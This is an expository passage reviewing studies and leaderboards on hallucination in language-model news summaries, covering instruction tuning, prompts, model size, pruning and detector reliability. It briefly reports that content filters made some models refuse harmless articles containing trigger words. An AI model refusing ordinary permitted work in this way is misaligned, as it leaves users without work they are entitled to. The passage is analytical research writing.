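Another possible reason is that the base models reworded less. Xu and colleagues noticed that the base Llama models included too much detail, while the tuned versions were more general. HHEM and similar detectors tend to give higher scores to text that stays close to the article's wording. In a small test with 20 articles, six people rated the summaries' relevance from 1 to 5. The base Llama 3.2 3B scored 2.1 and the tuned version scored 4.2. For this model, tuning made the summaries much more relevant but lowered their measured consistency by half a point.

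That explanation fits Qwen2 and InternLM2 less well. Their three pairs of base and tuned models had the largest drops in consistency, but the two versions in each pair had almost the same BERTScores, and the researchers saw no similar change in the level of detail. Instruction tuning may have made these small models less accurate, but nobody rated their summaries for faithfulness, so the drops could also be an effect of the detector.

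Odabaşı and Biricik's human ratings provide a limited check because they cover three other pairs of base and tuned models. Without examples, the base version of Llama 3 8B averaged 3.1 for faithfulness and the tuned version 2.3. The Mistral and SOLAR pairs differed by less than 0.1, with the base version slightly ahead. The samples are too small to show that tuning does harm, but they give no sign of the large benefit that instruction tuning had for GPT-3, even though people rated the summaries and the output was not cut at a line break.

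### Longer prompts and examples

A developer might try to make up for a small model's weaknesses with more careful instructions. Xu and colleagues tested three prompts on the 500 BBC articles from 2024. The first asked only for a two-sentence summary. The second also told the model that it was a helpful summary assistant. The third added four rules to the first prompt's plain request: capture the main points, be concise and informative, use simple language, and avoid unnecessary details or opinions.

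| Instruction-tuned model | Plain request | With a role | With four rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 0.5B | 89.6% | 89.8% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 92.4% | 90.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 94.0% | 94.8% | 91.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.6% | 96.2% | 94.6% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 97.6% | 96.4% | 97.2% |

All five models were slightly less consistent when given the four rules than when given the plain request, but only the smallest model's drop, 11.4 points with a margin of error of about 4.5, is clearly more than chance. The researchers suggest that such a small model struggles to balance several instructions.

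Length does not explain the drop. The smallest model's summaries grew from 65 words with the plain request to 150 with the role, but their consistency did not change. With the four rules, they averaged 151 words, but consistency fell sharply. None of the prompts told the models to use only facts from the article, so the experiment did not test whether that instruction would help.

Adding example summaries to the prompt had mixed effects. Odabaşı and Biricik used three short articles with summaries, after removing misleading information from some of the summaries. The proprietary models did about as well as they had without examples, but Gemma-7B returned nothing for 893 of the 938 XSum articles, and the base version of Mistral-7B returned nothing for 799. People still gave Gemma-7B an average faithfulness score of 3.0 and Mistral-7B 4.4, so the few summaries they rated can't have been typical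 of the models' output.

Their basic prompt was also elaborate. It told the model to act as a news editor, described the steps to follow and gave style instructions, because they believed small models need more guidance than large ones. They did not test a plain request, so they could not tell whether the guidance helped their smallest models or, as with Qwen2 0.5B, made them worse.

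## Public leaderboards that include frontier models

Most of the comparisons so far tested a fixed set of models once, and newer models soon replaced the ones tested. Public leaderboards add new models shortly after release. The best-known one for summaries belongs to Vectara, the company behind the HHEM detector. By 2025 it covered more than 130 models, according to Tamber and colleagues.

Vectara has a commercial interest in the results. It sells the full version of HHEM and a tool that corrects hallucinations, and it offered both to readers at the end of its announcement of the current leaderboard. High hallucination rates help to sell such products. Vectara also ranks its own model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, which came fifth in the August 2025 edition of the *Hallucination Leaderboard*. However, Tamber and colleagues, most of whom worked at Vectara, published some of the clearest evidence of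 HHEM's mistakes.

### The first dataset and its 2023 results

In the first edition of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, from November 2023, each model was prompted to summarise 1,000 short documents, relying only on the passage and covering its core information concisely. HHEM then scored every summary, and a model's hallucination rate was the share of its summaries that HHEM flagged.

Most documents came from CNN and the Daily Mail, with others from the BBC and Wikipedia. Their median length was about 217 words, and a quarter had 42 words or fewer, which leaves little to summarise. Content filters made some models reject harmless articles that contained trigger words, so Vectara counted only the 831 documents that every model had summarised. Vectara acknowledged that a program that copied sentences from the article would get a perfect score, and said it was not measuring the quality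 of the summaries.

By August 2025, Vectara had replaced its first detector, HHEM-1.0, with HHEM-2.1. For the six models below, the average summary length and the share of documents answered match to one decimal place in both editions, so the summaries were almost certainly the same and only the detector had changed.

| Model | Rate in 2023 | Rate in 2025 | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.0% | 1.8% | 81.1 |
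| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.5% | 1.9% | 84.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.1% | 5.9% | 84.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.6% | 11.3% | 119.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.9% | 10.5% | 82.1 |
| Claude 2 | 8.5% | 17.4% | 87.5 |

The new detector doubled the rates for Claude 2 and Llama 2 7B and cut GPT-4's by more than a third. It also increased the apparent effect of model size. In 2023, the rates for the three Llama 2 models were within 0.8 points of one another, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points. In 2025, the 7-billion-parameter version's rate was 5.4 points higher than the 70-billion version's, with a margin of 2.7. The first detector probably missed a real difference, since the smaller version also did much worse in RAGTruth's human annotations.

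Some readers drew conclusions about size from the early figures. Intel's *Do Smaller Models Hallucinate More?* noted that the company's 7-billion-parameter Neural Chat had a hallucination rate of 2.8%, compared with 3% for GPT-4, whose size it gave as an estimated 1.8 trillion parameters. That gap amounts to about two summaries across 831 documents. With the newer detector, a version of Neural Chat scored 2.6% and GPT-4 scored 1.8%, a difference also within the margin of error. The leaderboard showed a small model coming surprisingly close to GPT-4, but it never showed that Intel's model was better.

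### Small and large models from the same developer

The August 2025 edition lists several model families in many sizes. Vectara's *FaithJudge Hallucinations Benchmark* (2025) evaluates some of the same models with FaithJudge, the company's other method. Part of it uses 150 news articles from RAGTruth.

| Model | HHEM, first dataset | FaithJudge, news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 25.2% | 74.0% |
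| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 15.8% | 60.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 7.0% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.8% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4.2% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.3% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.9% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.4% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.0% | 8.7% |

The FaithJudge rates overstate how often models hallucinate when summarising everyday news. Tamber and colleagues kept only articles on which at least one of RAGTruth's six models had hallucinated, so the articles are harder than average. They also counted invalid responses, such as a failure to summarise the article, as hallucinations, which may have raised the smallest models' rates.

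Both methods show hallucination rates falling steeply up to about 7 or 8 billion parameters, but their results differ above that size. HHEM showed no clear difference between Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, while FaithJudge flagged 39 of the 7B model's 150 summaries and 19 of the 72B model's 150, a gap of 13 percentage points with a margin of error of about 9.

FaithJudge is probably more accurate here. HHEM gave Qwen2.5 7B a lower hallucination rate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet or either Llama 3.1 model in FaithBench, but FaithBench's annotators found more unwanted hallucinations in its summaries than in any other model's. Tamber and colleagues compared the HHEM and FaithJudge rankings of all ten FaithBench models with the annotators' ranking, counting every type of hallucination. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, the HHEM leaderboard put 16 in the wrong order and FaithJudge put 6, while a random ranking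 would average 22 or 23.

This comparison favours FaithJudge, because it was applied to the same passages the annotators had marked, while the HHEM ranking came from the whole leaderboard. Still, the annotators' verdict on Qwen2.5 7B is consistent with FaithJudge's results on news.

Small models have also improved from one generation to the next. Qwen3 0.6B had an HHEM rate of 3.7%, compared with 25.2% for Qwen2.5 0.5B. Vectara ran the Qwen3 models with reasoning mode off, and the six sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters all scored between 2.2% and 4.4%. Google's Gemma 3 models scored 5.3% with 1 billion parameters, 3.7% with 4 billion, 2.8% with 12 billion and 3.0% with 27 billion. FaithJudge did not cover either family, so the gaps between sizes may look small partly because HHEM missed some errors, as seems to have happened with Qwen2.5.

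Model size makes little difference within proprietary families on either leaderboard, as far as size can be inferred from product names. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano had HHEM hallucination rates of 2.0%, 2.2% and 2.0%. FaithJudge flagged 17 of GPT-4.1's 150 news summaries and 16 of GPT-4.1 mini's.

None of the models in Vectara's 2025 table is a fine-tuned summariser like BART or PEGASUS. The closest is FLAN-T5-large, a sequence-to-sequence model from Google whose instruction tuning included XSum and CNN/DailyMail. Its hallucination rate was 18.3%, although its summaries averaged only 21 words, the shortest in the table. XSum's reference summaries average 23 words, so the model may have learned from them to add unsupported facts as well as to write briefly. Its small size and age may also have contributed, and the rate alone is not enough to separate these effects.

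### The replacement: longer articles from many fields

By 2025, the best models had become hard to tell apart on the first dataset. The leader, AntGroup's Finix-S1-32B, had a hallucination rate of 0.6%, and GPT-4o, in fifteenth place, had 1.5%. On 831 documents, those rates amount to 5 and 12 flagged summaries. Late that year, Vectara replaced the dataset with one of more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens. The articles cover law, medicine, finance, technology, science, education, business, stocks, politics and sports.

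Vectara classed 3,792 of the articles as low in complexity and 3,939 as high. Its example of a simple text is a journalist's news feature about her panic attacks, and its example of a complex one is a passage from an electronic device's manual on how the voltage on various pins determines the order in which the device tries to start up.

Vectara keeps the new dataset private so that developers can't tune their models to it, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the results. The detector also changed, and DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard* identifies the new one as HHEM-2.3.

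The new prompt is stricter. Under it, the model must use only the passage, make no inferences, ignore its own knowledge and keep the summary within 20% of the original length. The prompt also includes a fixed sentence for the model to use if the text is unreadable, irrelevant or contains too little information to summarise.

At launch, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate among the models Vectara discussed, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a far more capable model that Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6% and ranked outside the top 25. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b all exceeded 10%.

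Some of these models had done well on the first dataset, where gpt-oss-120b had a rate of 2.4% and Grok-4 had 4.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.3%. Because Vectara changed the articles, the prompt and the detector together, readers can't tell from the two sets of figures which change made the difference.

By March 2026, GPT-5.4 nano, a small version of GPT-5.4, had a hallucination rate of 3.1% on the new dataset, compared with 4.1% for Llama 3.3 70B and 4.8% for Qwen3-8B. With this many articles, the margin of error for each rate is only about half a point, so detector errors matter far more than chance. In May 2026, the table still lacked Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max (CodingFleet, 2026), so these figures don't cover the frontier models of late 2026.

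The new rates are also a poor guide to hallucination in news summaries. Vectara found higher rates for longer articles and for complex ones, and consistent differences between subjects, so an average that includes legal texts and technical manuals is of little use to a newsroom that summarises 500-word stories. A model that does poorly on a 20,000-word document may do well on a short news report. For ordinary news, the first dataset and FaithJudge's RAGTruth articles are more relevant, even though they cover older models.

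Refusals also matter more on the new leaderboard, which judges each model only on the articles it summarised and separately reports the share it answered. The first leaderboard judged every model on the same 831 documents. Microsoft's Phi-4 answered every document in the first dataset but only 80.7% in the new one, perhaps because the new prompt allows models to decline.

Suppose a model summarizes 80.7% of the articles it is given, refuses the rest, and hallucinates in 4% of its summaries. If it would have hallucinated on 15% of the articles it refused, its rate on the full set would be about 6.1% (0.807 × 4% + 0.193 × 15%), so refusing the hardest articles would have lowered its measured rate by about a third.

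### Why some reasoning models score worse

A reasoning model generates intermediate steps before its final answer, which helps with mathematics and programming. Several of these models have high hallucination rates on Vectara's leaderboards, but there are many exceptions. Some possible causes fit the figures better than others.

Refusals can't explain the gap between the two Gemini models at launch. Vectara's top-25 chart left out models that answered fewer than 95% of the articles, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ranked first on it, so that model answered at least 95%. Even if it had refused the other 5% and would have gotten them all wrong, its rate would have been about 8.1%, well below Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6%.

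In the best-known case, DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had a hallucination rate of 14.3% on the first dataset, while DeepSeek V3, which answers directly, had 3.9%. Summary length doesn't explain the difference, because R1's summaries were shorter, averaging 77 words against V3's 88. An updated R1 from May 2025 averaged 139 words but had a lower rate than the original, at 7.7%. Length may matter more for QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Qwen's developers, which averaged 202 words and had a rate of 16.1%, compared with 68 words and 3.0% for Qwen2.5 32B.

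A model's hallucination rate generally doesn't rise when it reasons more, which is evidence against reasoning itself causing hallucinations. On the first dataset, GPT-5 had a rate of 4.9% with minimal reasoning and 1.4% with high reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a rate of 4.4% without reasoning and 4.5% with it. FaithJudge tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in both modes on the 150 news articles. Across the three models, it flagged 61 of 450 summaries without reasoning and 56 of 450 with it.

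Training a model to reason may have side effects even when the reasoning itself does no harm. Xu and Mendelevitch conclude in *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* that reasoning is probably not the main cause of R1's high hallucination rate. They found that R1 tends to "overhelp" by adding correct facts that the passage doesn't contain, so many of its hallucinations are benign. In the bridge example, R1 would be likely to add the opening date.

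In *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*, Bao, Xu and Mendelevitch compared the two models using both HHEM and the method from Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark, which uses language models as judges. R1 did worse on both. But both methods check a summary against its source, so they can count a true statement as an error if the source doesn't contain it. A similar increase can also occur in a model that answers without reasoning first. V3 still answered this way after DeepSeek updated it in March 2025, but its hallucination rate on the first dataset rose from 3.9% to 8.0%.

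Reasoning models may also draw more inferences from the text. Given the bridge story, a model might write that lorry drivers will need another route on Saturday night. Most readers would accept that, but the new prompt forbids inference and a strict detector might flag it. If so, some of the high rates on the new leaderboard come from reasonable inferences. Vectara's announcement does not report a human check of the flagged summaries, so the size of this effect is unknown.

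FaithJudge provides a partial check, at least for older models and ordinary news. It flagged 8.0% of the updated R1's news summaries, fewer than for GPT-4o. This is consistent with R1's errors being mostly benign, because FaithJudge passed more than half of the benign hallucinations in FaithBench. But it flagged about 19% to 23% of o3's summaries, depending on the reasoning setting, and 23% to 30% of o4-mini's. It also flagged 30% of summaries from QwQ-32B, the full release of the earlier preview, compared with 13% from Qwen2.5 32B. For these models, detector error and harmless additions seem unlikely to explain the whole gap, and the problem also appears on news.

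### Where the rankings disagree

The table compares HHEM's rates on the first dataset with FaithJudge's rates on the RAGTruth news articles and on 72 of FaithBench's difficult passages. All the models except Phi-4 and R1 are proprietary.

| Model | HHEM, first dataset | FaithJudge, news | FaithJudge, difficult passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.7% | 6.7% | 29.2% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 0.8% | 8.0% | 34.7% |
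| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 1.1% | 9.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 10.0% | 40.3% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1.9% | 8.7% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.0% | 11.3% | 36.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4% | 14.7% | 38.9% |
| Phi-4 | 4.7% | 8.0% | 44.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.8% | 12.7% | 45.8% |
| o3* | 6.8% | 19.3% | 36.1% |
| DeepSeek R1, May 2025 | 7.7% | 8.0% | 20.8% |

*FaithJudge figures are for the medium reasoning setting.

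R1 has the highest hallucination rate of these models according to HHEM, but it ties for the second-lowest on FaithJudge's news articles and has the lowest on the difficult passages. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, does about as well on news as the best proprietary models here but does worse than they do on the difficult passages. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini do well in all three columns. FaithJudge also uses o3-mini as its judge, though other judges ranked it highly too.

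With only 150 news articles, a rate of 10% has a margin of error of nearly 5 points, and two models with rates near 10% must differ by about 7 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Most of the ranking in the news column is therefore uncertain. For example, the figures can't show that GPT-4.1 is worse than GPT-3.5-Turbo, which OpenAI released about two years earlier, but they are no evidence that it is better.

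FaithJudge's official ranking combines summaries with answers to questions and descriptions of businesses written from structured data, so its separate columns are more useful for news. Llama 3.1 8B ranked 35th of 46 models, with an overall rate of 28.4%, but more than half of its flagged responses were business descriptions. FaithJudge flagged 19 of Llama's news summaries, the same number as for Claude Opus 4, which ranked 27th.

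The later releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, had the fewest flagged news summaries, with 7 each. The March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the table had 14. That difference could be due to chance, but it is as large as many of the gaps between different developers' models.

FACTS Grounding, from Google DeepMind, tests whether responses to long documents stay within the source. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro act as judges. Using models from different developers reduces the risk that a judge will favour its own output. Galileo's public hallucination index used only GPT-4o as its judge.

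The fact-checking website Lenz cites early FACTS Grounding scores of 83.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental, 82.9% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 80.0% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, where higher is better. The first score has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the first two models are effectively tied. These scores imply error rates of at least 16%, far above the same models' rates on Vectara's first dataset, but the two benchmarks use different documents and tasks.

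The three models, however, rank in the same order on both leaderboards. Vectara's first dataset gave Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental a hallucination rate of 1.3%, Gemini 1.5 Flash 6.6% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 9.1%. Google sold 1.5 Flash as lighter and cheaper than 1.5 Pro, but Flash did slightly better with both kinds of judge. This was true even though 1.5 Pro was one of the judges in FACTS Grounding.

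## Experiments that vary model size within one family

A ranking of models from different developers can't isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in their training text and tuning. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, gives an example from outside news. When answering from medical documents, a version of Google's Gemma 4 with about 4 billion parameters had a hallucination rate of 2.6% to 3.6%, depending on the prompt. Gemma 3n, another Google model of about the same size, had a rate of 6.3% to 6.7%, and Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, had a rate of 1.0% to 3.7%. Comparing Qwen3.5 with Gemma 3n would suggest that size matters a great deal, but comparing it with Gemma 4 would suggest that size hardly matters.

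Models of equal size differ on news summaries too, as Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B did in RAGTruth.

A better test compares different sizes of model from one developer's family, which usually share an architecture, most of their training text and a tuning procedure. In *The Hallucinations Leaderboard*, Hong, Gema and colleagues (2024) compared 20 open-weight models on 15 tasks. They found that a model's results were closer to those of other models in its family than to those of other models of its type, such as base or instruction-tuned.

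Models within one family differ in more than size. A larger model takes more computation to train on the same text, so the measured effect of size includes the effect of the extra computation. Developers may also train models of different sizes on different amounts of text, or train a small model to imitate a large one.

### Scoring a good summary against a bad one

Tam and colleagues compared 23 models from six families, with 1 billion to 176 billion parameters. They gave each model an article and two finished summaries, and recorded how often it gave the higher score to the summary consistent with the article.

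The XSum part has 3,124 pairs of summaries for 500 articles. The inconsistent summaries came from seven models fine-tuned on XSum, including versions of BART and PEGASUS. The consistent ones were BBC reference summaries, but the researchers had to edit about 90% of them to remove unsupported details. One reference, for example, described a British man who went missing while climbing Vietnam's highest mountain. The article did not say it was the highest, so the researchers called it "a mountain" in the edited version.

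The score starts from the probability that a model gives each token of a summary. Let *d* be the article and *s*₁ to *s*_T the tokens of the summary. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole summary, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log P(*s* | *d*) = Σ log P(*s*_t | *d*, *s*₁, …, *s*_{t−1})

This sum has two faults as a measure of consistency. It favours short summaries, because every extra token adds another negative number. It also favours summaries made of common words and phrases, which are probable whatever the article is about. Dividing by the number of tokens corrects for length. Subtracting the same average calculated without the article corrects for common wording:

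score = (1/*T*) Σ log P(*s*_t | *d*, *s*₁, …, *s*_{t−1}) − (1/*T*) Σ log P(*s*_t | *s*₁, …, *s*_{t−1})

This is the length-normalised pointwise mutual information, which measures how much the article raises the average log-probability per token. The paper's printed formula has the logarithm outside each sum, but its description of the method requires the logarithm inside.

Take two three-word summaries of the bridge story, with invented probabilities and each word as one token.

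| Summary | Token | Probability with article | Probability without article | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Lorries | 0.20 | 0.01 | 20 |
| | barred | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 |
| | Saturday | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Inconsistent | Cars | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 |
| | barred | 0.25 | 0.10 | 2.5 |
| | Saturday | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 |

Given the article, the inconsistent summary is more probable than the consistent one (0.05 against 0.04). But "cars" was a likelier first word even without the article. The score is the average natural logarithm of the ratios, and the model passes because the consistent summary scores higher (2.23 against 1.54).

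The position of the logarithm matters when one word is very improbable. If the model gave "barred" a probability of only 0.001 after "Cars", because the article says that cars can cross, the inconsistent summary's score would drop from 1.54 to −0.31. With the formula as printed, it would drop only from 0.51 to 0.43.

### Small gains with size, and one exception

The table shows how often the consistent XSum summary got the higher score in the three model families with the most sizes. None of these models had been trained on XSum's reference summaries.

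| Parameters | OPT | BLOOM | GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.3 billion | 69.7% | 68.8% | 72.1% |
| 1.7 billion | – | 70.5% | – |
| 2.7 to 3 billion | 71.3% | 72.6% | 72.3% |
| 6 to 7.1 billion | 71.3% | 71.8% | 75.4% |
| 13 to 20 billion | 72.9% | – | 73.4% |
| 30 billion | 73.8% | – | – |
| 66 billion | 73.9% | – | – |
| 175 to 176 billion | 75.1% | 72.4% | – |

OPT's score rose 5.4 points as its size grew 135-fold, or about 2.5 points for each tenfold increase. BLOOM did no better at 176 billion parameters than at 3 billion. The margin of error for each score is at least 1.6 points, and probably more because each article supplies about six pairs. Most of the differences between neighbouring sizes could therefore be due to chance, but OPT's overall gain probably isn't.

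T0 was the exception. Its score fell from 57.6% with 3 billion parameters to 46.6% with 11 billion, below the 50% expected from random guessing. T0 and FLAN-T5, the two families trained on XSum, both did worse than the others, and Tam and colleagues suggest that XSum's unreliable references are the reason.

Another of their tests supports this explanation for T0. They paired each edited reference with its unsupported original. The larger T0 gave the edited version the higher score in only 29.6% of pairs and the smaller T0 in 53.2%, while every model that had not trained on XSum did so in more than 80%. The larger T0 may have learned to imitate XSum's summaries more closely. FLAN-T5 doesn't fit this pattern, since its larger version did slightly better than its smaller one on both tests.

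On CNN/DailyMail, where the inconsistent summaries were copied verbatim from the article, nearly every model failed to favor the consistent summary. BLOOM gave it the higher score in 9.6% of pairs according to the paper's text, or 9.2% according to its appendix. Size made no clear difference. From the smallest version to the largest, OPT's rate rose from 8.1% to 10.7% and BLOOM's fell from 11.2% to 9.2%.

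Copying seems to have caused this failure. BLOOM scored the reference higher in only 10.8% of pairs even when the copied summary was consistent with the article. A copied sentence is easy to predict with the article and hard to predict without it, so the subtraction gives it a very high score whether or not it is misleading.

### Why scoring well is different from writing well

When Tam and colleagues scored each XSum summary by its probability given the article, without subtracting its probability when the article is absent, BLOOM's result fell from 72.4% to 48.6% and OPT-175B's from 75.1% to 48.1%. This score is the closest to how the models write summaries, because they choose tokens by their probability given the article. Under it, both models gave the factually inconsistent summary the higher probability in slightly more than half of the pairs. OPT's largest version still scored 2.9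 points higher than its smallest, but BLOOM's largest scored 0.7 points lower than its smallest.

Plain probability is biased towards short summaries, so these figures don't give a hallucination rate either. A model can also generate many other summaries, and the one it produces may be better or worse than the two compared here.

The test also uses mistakes made by other models, so a model could recognise most errors by BART and PEGASUS and still make many of its own. Tam and colleagues had the seven models that wrote the inconsistent XSum summaries score one another's output, and each generally did worst on its own mistakes. This is to be expected, because a model writes a false statement when it assigns that statement a high probability.

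### Size and errors in written summaries

Studies that check what models write measure hallucination more directly. In RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues found that the larger Llama 2 chat models hallucinated less often when summarizing news. They also tested the same models on two other tasks.

| Task | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 46% | 31% | 22% |
| Answers to questions from given passages | 52% | 40% | 32% |
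| Descriptions written from structured data | 86% | 95% | 84% |

Increasing model size reduced hallucination in question answering about as steadily as in news summaries, but made little difference to descriptions written from structured data, such as a table of facts about a business. An average over several tasks can therefore hide or exaggerate the effect of size on news summaries.

The effect was much smaller on XSum. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026), a study of how models use the text in their prompt, reports hallucination rates from annotations by Kuleshova and colleagues. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 34.9% of 746 summaries and Llama 2 13B in 32.3% of 730. The 2.6-point difference is within the margin of error of about 5 points, whereas the same increase in size lowered the rate by 15 points in RAGTruth. XSum summaries are only one sentence long, which gives a weaker model less room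 to add mistakes, but the two studies also used different annotations.

Using a newer generation of Llama reduced hallucination at least as much as using a larger model. Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated in 28.9% of its XSum summaries, 6 percentage points less than Llama 2 7B, a difference slightly larger than the margin of error. It also hallucinated less than the larger Llama 2 13B, but that difference could be due to chance.

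### Four sizes of Qwen2.5

Zhang, Wang and Meng included four instruction-tuned sizes of Qwen2.5 in their HHEM test. The second column shows the share of summaries flagged, and the third shows one minus the average HHEM score. Lower is better in both.

| Parameters | Flagged summaries | One minus average HHEM score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 45% | 0.36 |
| 1.5 billion | 46% | 0.40 |
| 3 billion | 35% | 0.30 |
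| 7 billion | 32% | 0.27 |

Most of the improvement came between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The researchers suggest that models of intermediate size may be less stable, because the 1.5-billion version did worse than the smallest one. A single model and a one-point difference in flagged summaries are weak evidence for this. On both of Vectara's leaderboards, the 1.5-billion version did clearly better than the 0.5-billion one.

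The rates can't be right. On labelled summaries from the same collection, HHEM flagged 20.6% of those without a hallucination and 32.2% of those with one. If it behaved the same way on Qwen's summaries, the share it flagged would fall between those two figures, but for three of the four Qwen models the share is higher. HHEM must have behaved differently on these summaries, so the correction formula for detector errors can't recover the true rates.

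Output length may also have affected the comparison. The prompt set a limit of 100 words, and the smaller Qwen models wrote summaries that were far too short or far too long more often than the larger ones did. Some of the smaller models' output may have been flagged because they had trouble following the instructions rather than understanding the article.

### The Hallucinations Leaderboard

Hong and colleagues found that larger models were more faithful in every family they compared. Faithfulness scores rose from 32.1 to 34.3 between the 125-million- and 2.7-billion-parameter versions of GPT-Neo, from 34.3 to 38.4 between the 560-million and 7.1-billion versions of BLOOM, and from 38.7 to 42.3 between the 7-billion and 13-billion versions of Llama 2 chat.

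These scores are weak evidence about hallucination in news summaries. Each one averages nine tasks, including reading comprehension, following instructions and spotting hallucinations in dialogue. Only two of the nine involve summarizing news, from XSum and CNN/DailyMail, and both are scored with ROUGE-L, which measures faithfulness poorly.

An appendix to the paper has a more relevant test, which used a detector called FactKB to score each summary against its article (higher is better).

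| Model | XSum, base | XSum, instruction-tuned | CNN/DailyMail, base | CNN/DailyMail, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 80.8 | 47.6 | 89.8 | 84.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 77.3 | 49.2 | 96.3 | 91.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.6 | 49.3 | 95.6 | 98.6 |
| Falcon 7B | 39.6 | 67.5 | 95.6 | 94.9 |

On CNN/DailyMail, the larger Llama 2 scored about 6.5 points higher than the smaller one, both before and after instruction tuning. On XSum, the difference was small and neither model scored consistently higher, much as in the human annotations of Llama 2.

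The results for instruction tuning are harder to interpret. On XSum, it lowered the Llama models' scores by about 30 points but raised Mistral's by 18 and Falcon's by 28. These changes are probably so large because the models responded to the prompt differently. Hong and colleagues suspect that some models wrote accurate text related to the article without summarising it, because the FactKB scores were high while the ROUGE-L scores were low.

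They left FactKB out of their main results because it rated some output from the 13-billion-parameter Llama below that of the 7-billion version, which did not match their other findings. Disagreement with an expected trend is a poor reason to exclude a measure, especially in favour of ROUGE-L. But the appendix doesn't show whether FactKB was right, since nobody checked its ratings of these models by hand.

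### Removing half of a model's weights

Developers can also shrink a model after training. In *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2024), Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues removed half of the weights from five instruction-tuned models and found fewer signs of hallucination afterwards. This appears to contradict the finding that larger models hallucinate less.

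Pruning sets a model's least important weights to zero. The study used two pruning methods, SparseGPT and Wanda. Wanda scores each weight's importance by multiplying its absolute value by the typical size of the input it acts on. It would therefore prune a weight of 1 on an input of size 2 (score 2) before a weight of 0.1 on an input of size 50 (score 5). SparseGPT uses a more elaborate estimate of importance and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the pruned ones.

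The five models were Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and OPT-IML 30B. The researchers dropped two others, Falcon 7B and OPT-IML 1.3B, because pruning damaged their general language ability too much. The results therefore apply only to models that tolerate pruning fairly well.

Three of the five datasets, FactCC (311 articles), Polytope (634) and SummEval (100), contain news, all of it from CNN/DailyMail. The other two contain legal contracts and reports of medical trials.

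The study used three automatic measures, two versions of the SummaC detector and HaRiM+, which estimates the risk of hallucination from the probabilities that a summarisation model assigns to the words of a summary. For each measure, the researchers divided the original model's score by the pruned model's score, so a ratio below 1 favours the pruned model. They report a significantly lower risk after pruning in 284 of 300 comparisons.

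The table averages the ratios over the three news datasets for SparseGPT, using a pattern that removes two of every four neighbouring weights.

| Model | SummaC, sentence-matching version | HaRiM+ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| OPT-IML 30B | 0.85 | 0.87 |

These are ratios of scores, not of hallucination rates. A ratio of 0.53 means that the pruned model's consistency score was nearly twice the original's, but the pruned model did not necessarily hallucinate half as often. The models that benefited most also differ between the two measures.

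Human evaluation gave weaker results. Two people compared summaries of 100 news articles by an original model and its pruned version, without knowing which was which, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers chose Llama 2 7B because it had gained the most from pruning and Mistral 7B because it had gained the least. The table shows how often people picked each summary for each question. They could also pick neither.

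| Question | Llama 2 7B, original | Llama 2 7B, pruned | Mistral 7B, original | Mistral 7B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which has more hallucinations? | 31 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| Which leaves out more crucial information? | 5 | 18 | 9 | 13 |
| Which repeats itself more? | 0 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Which is closer to the article's meaning? | 28 | 21 | 31 | 23 |

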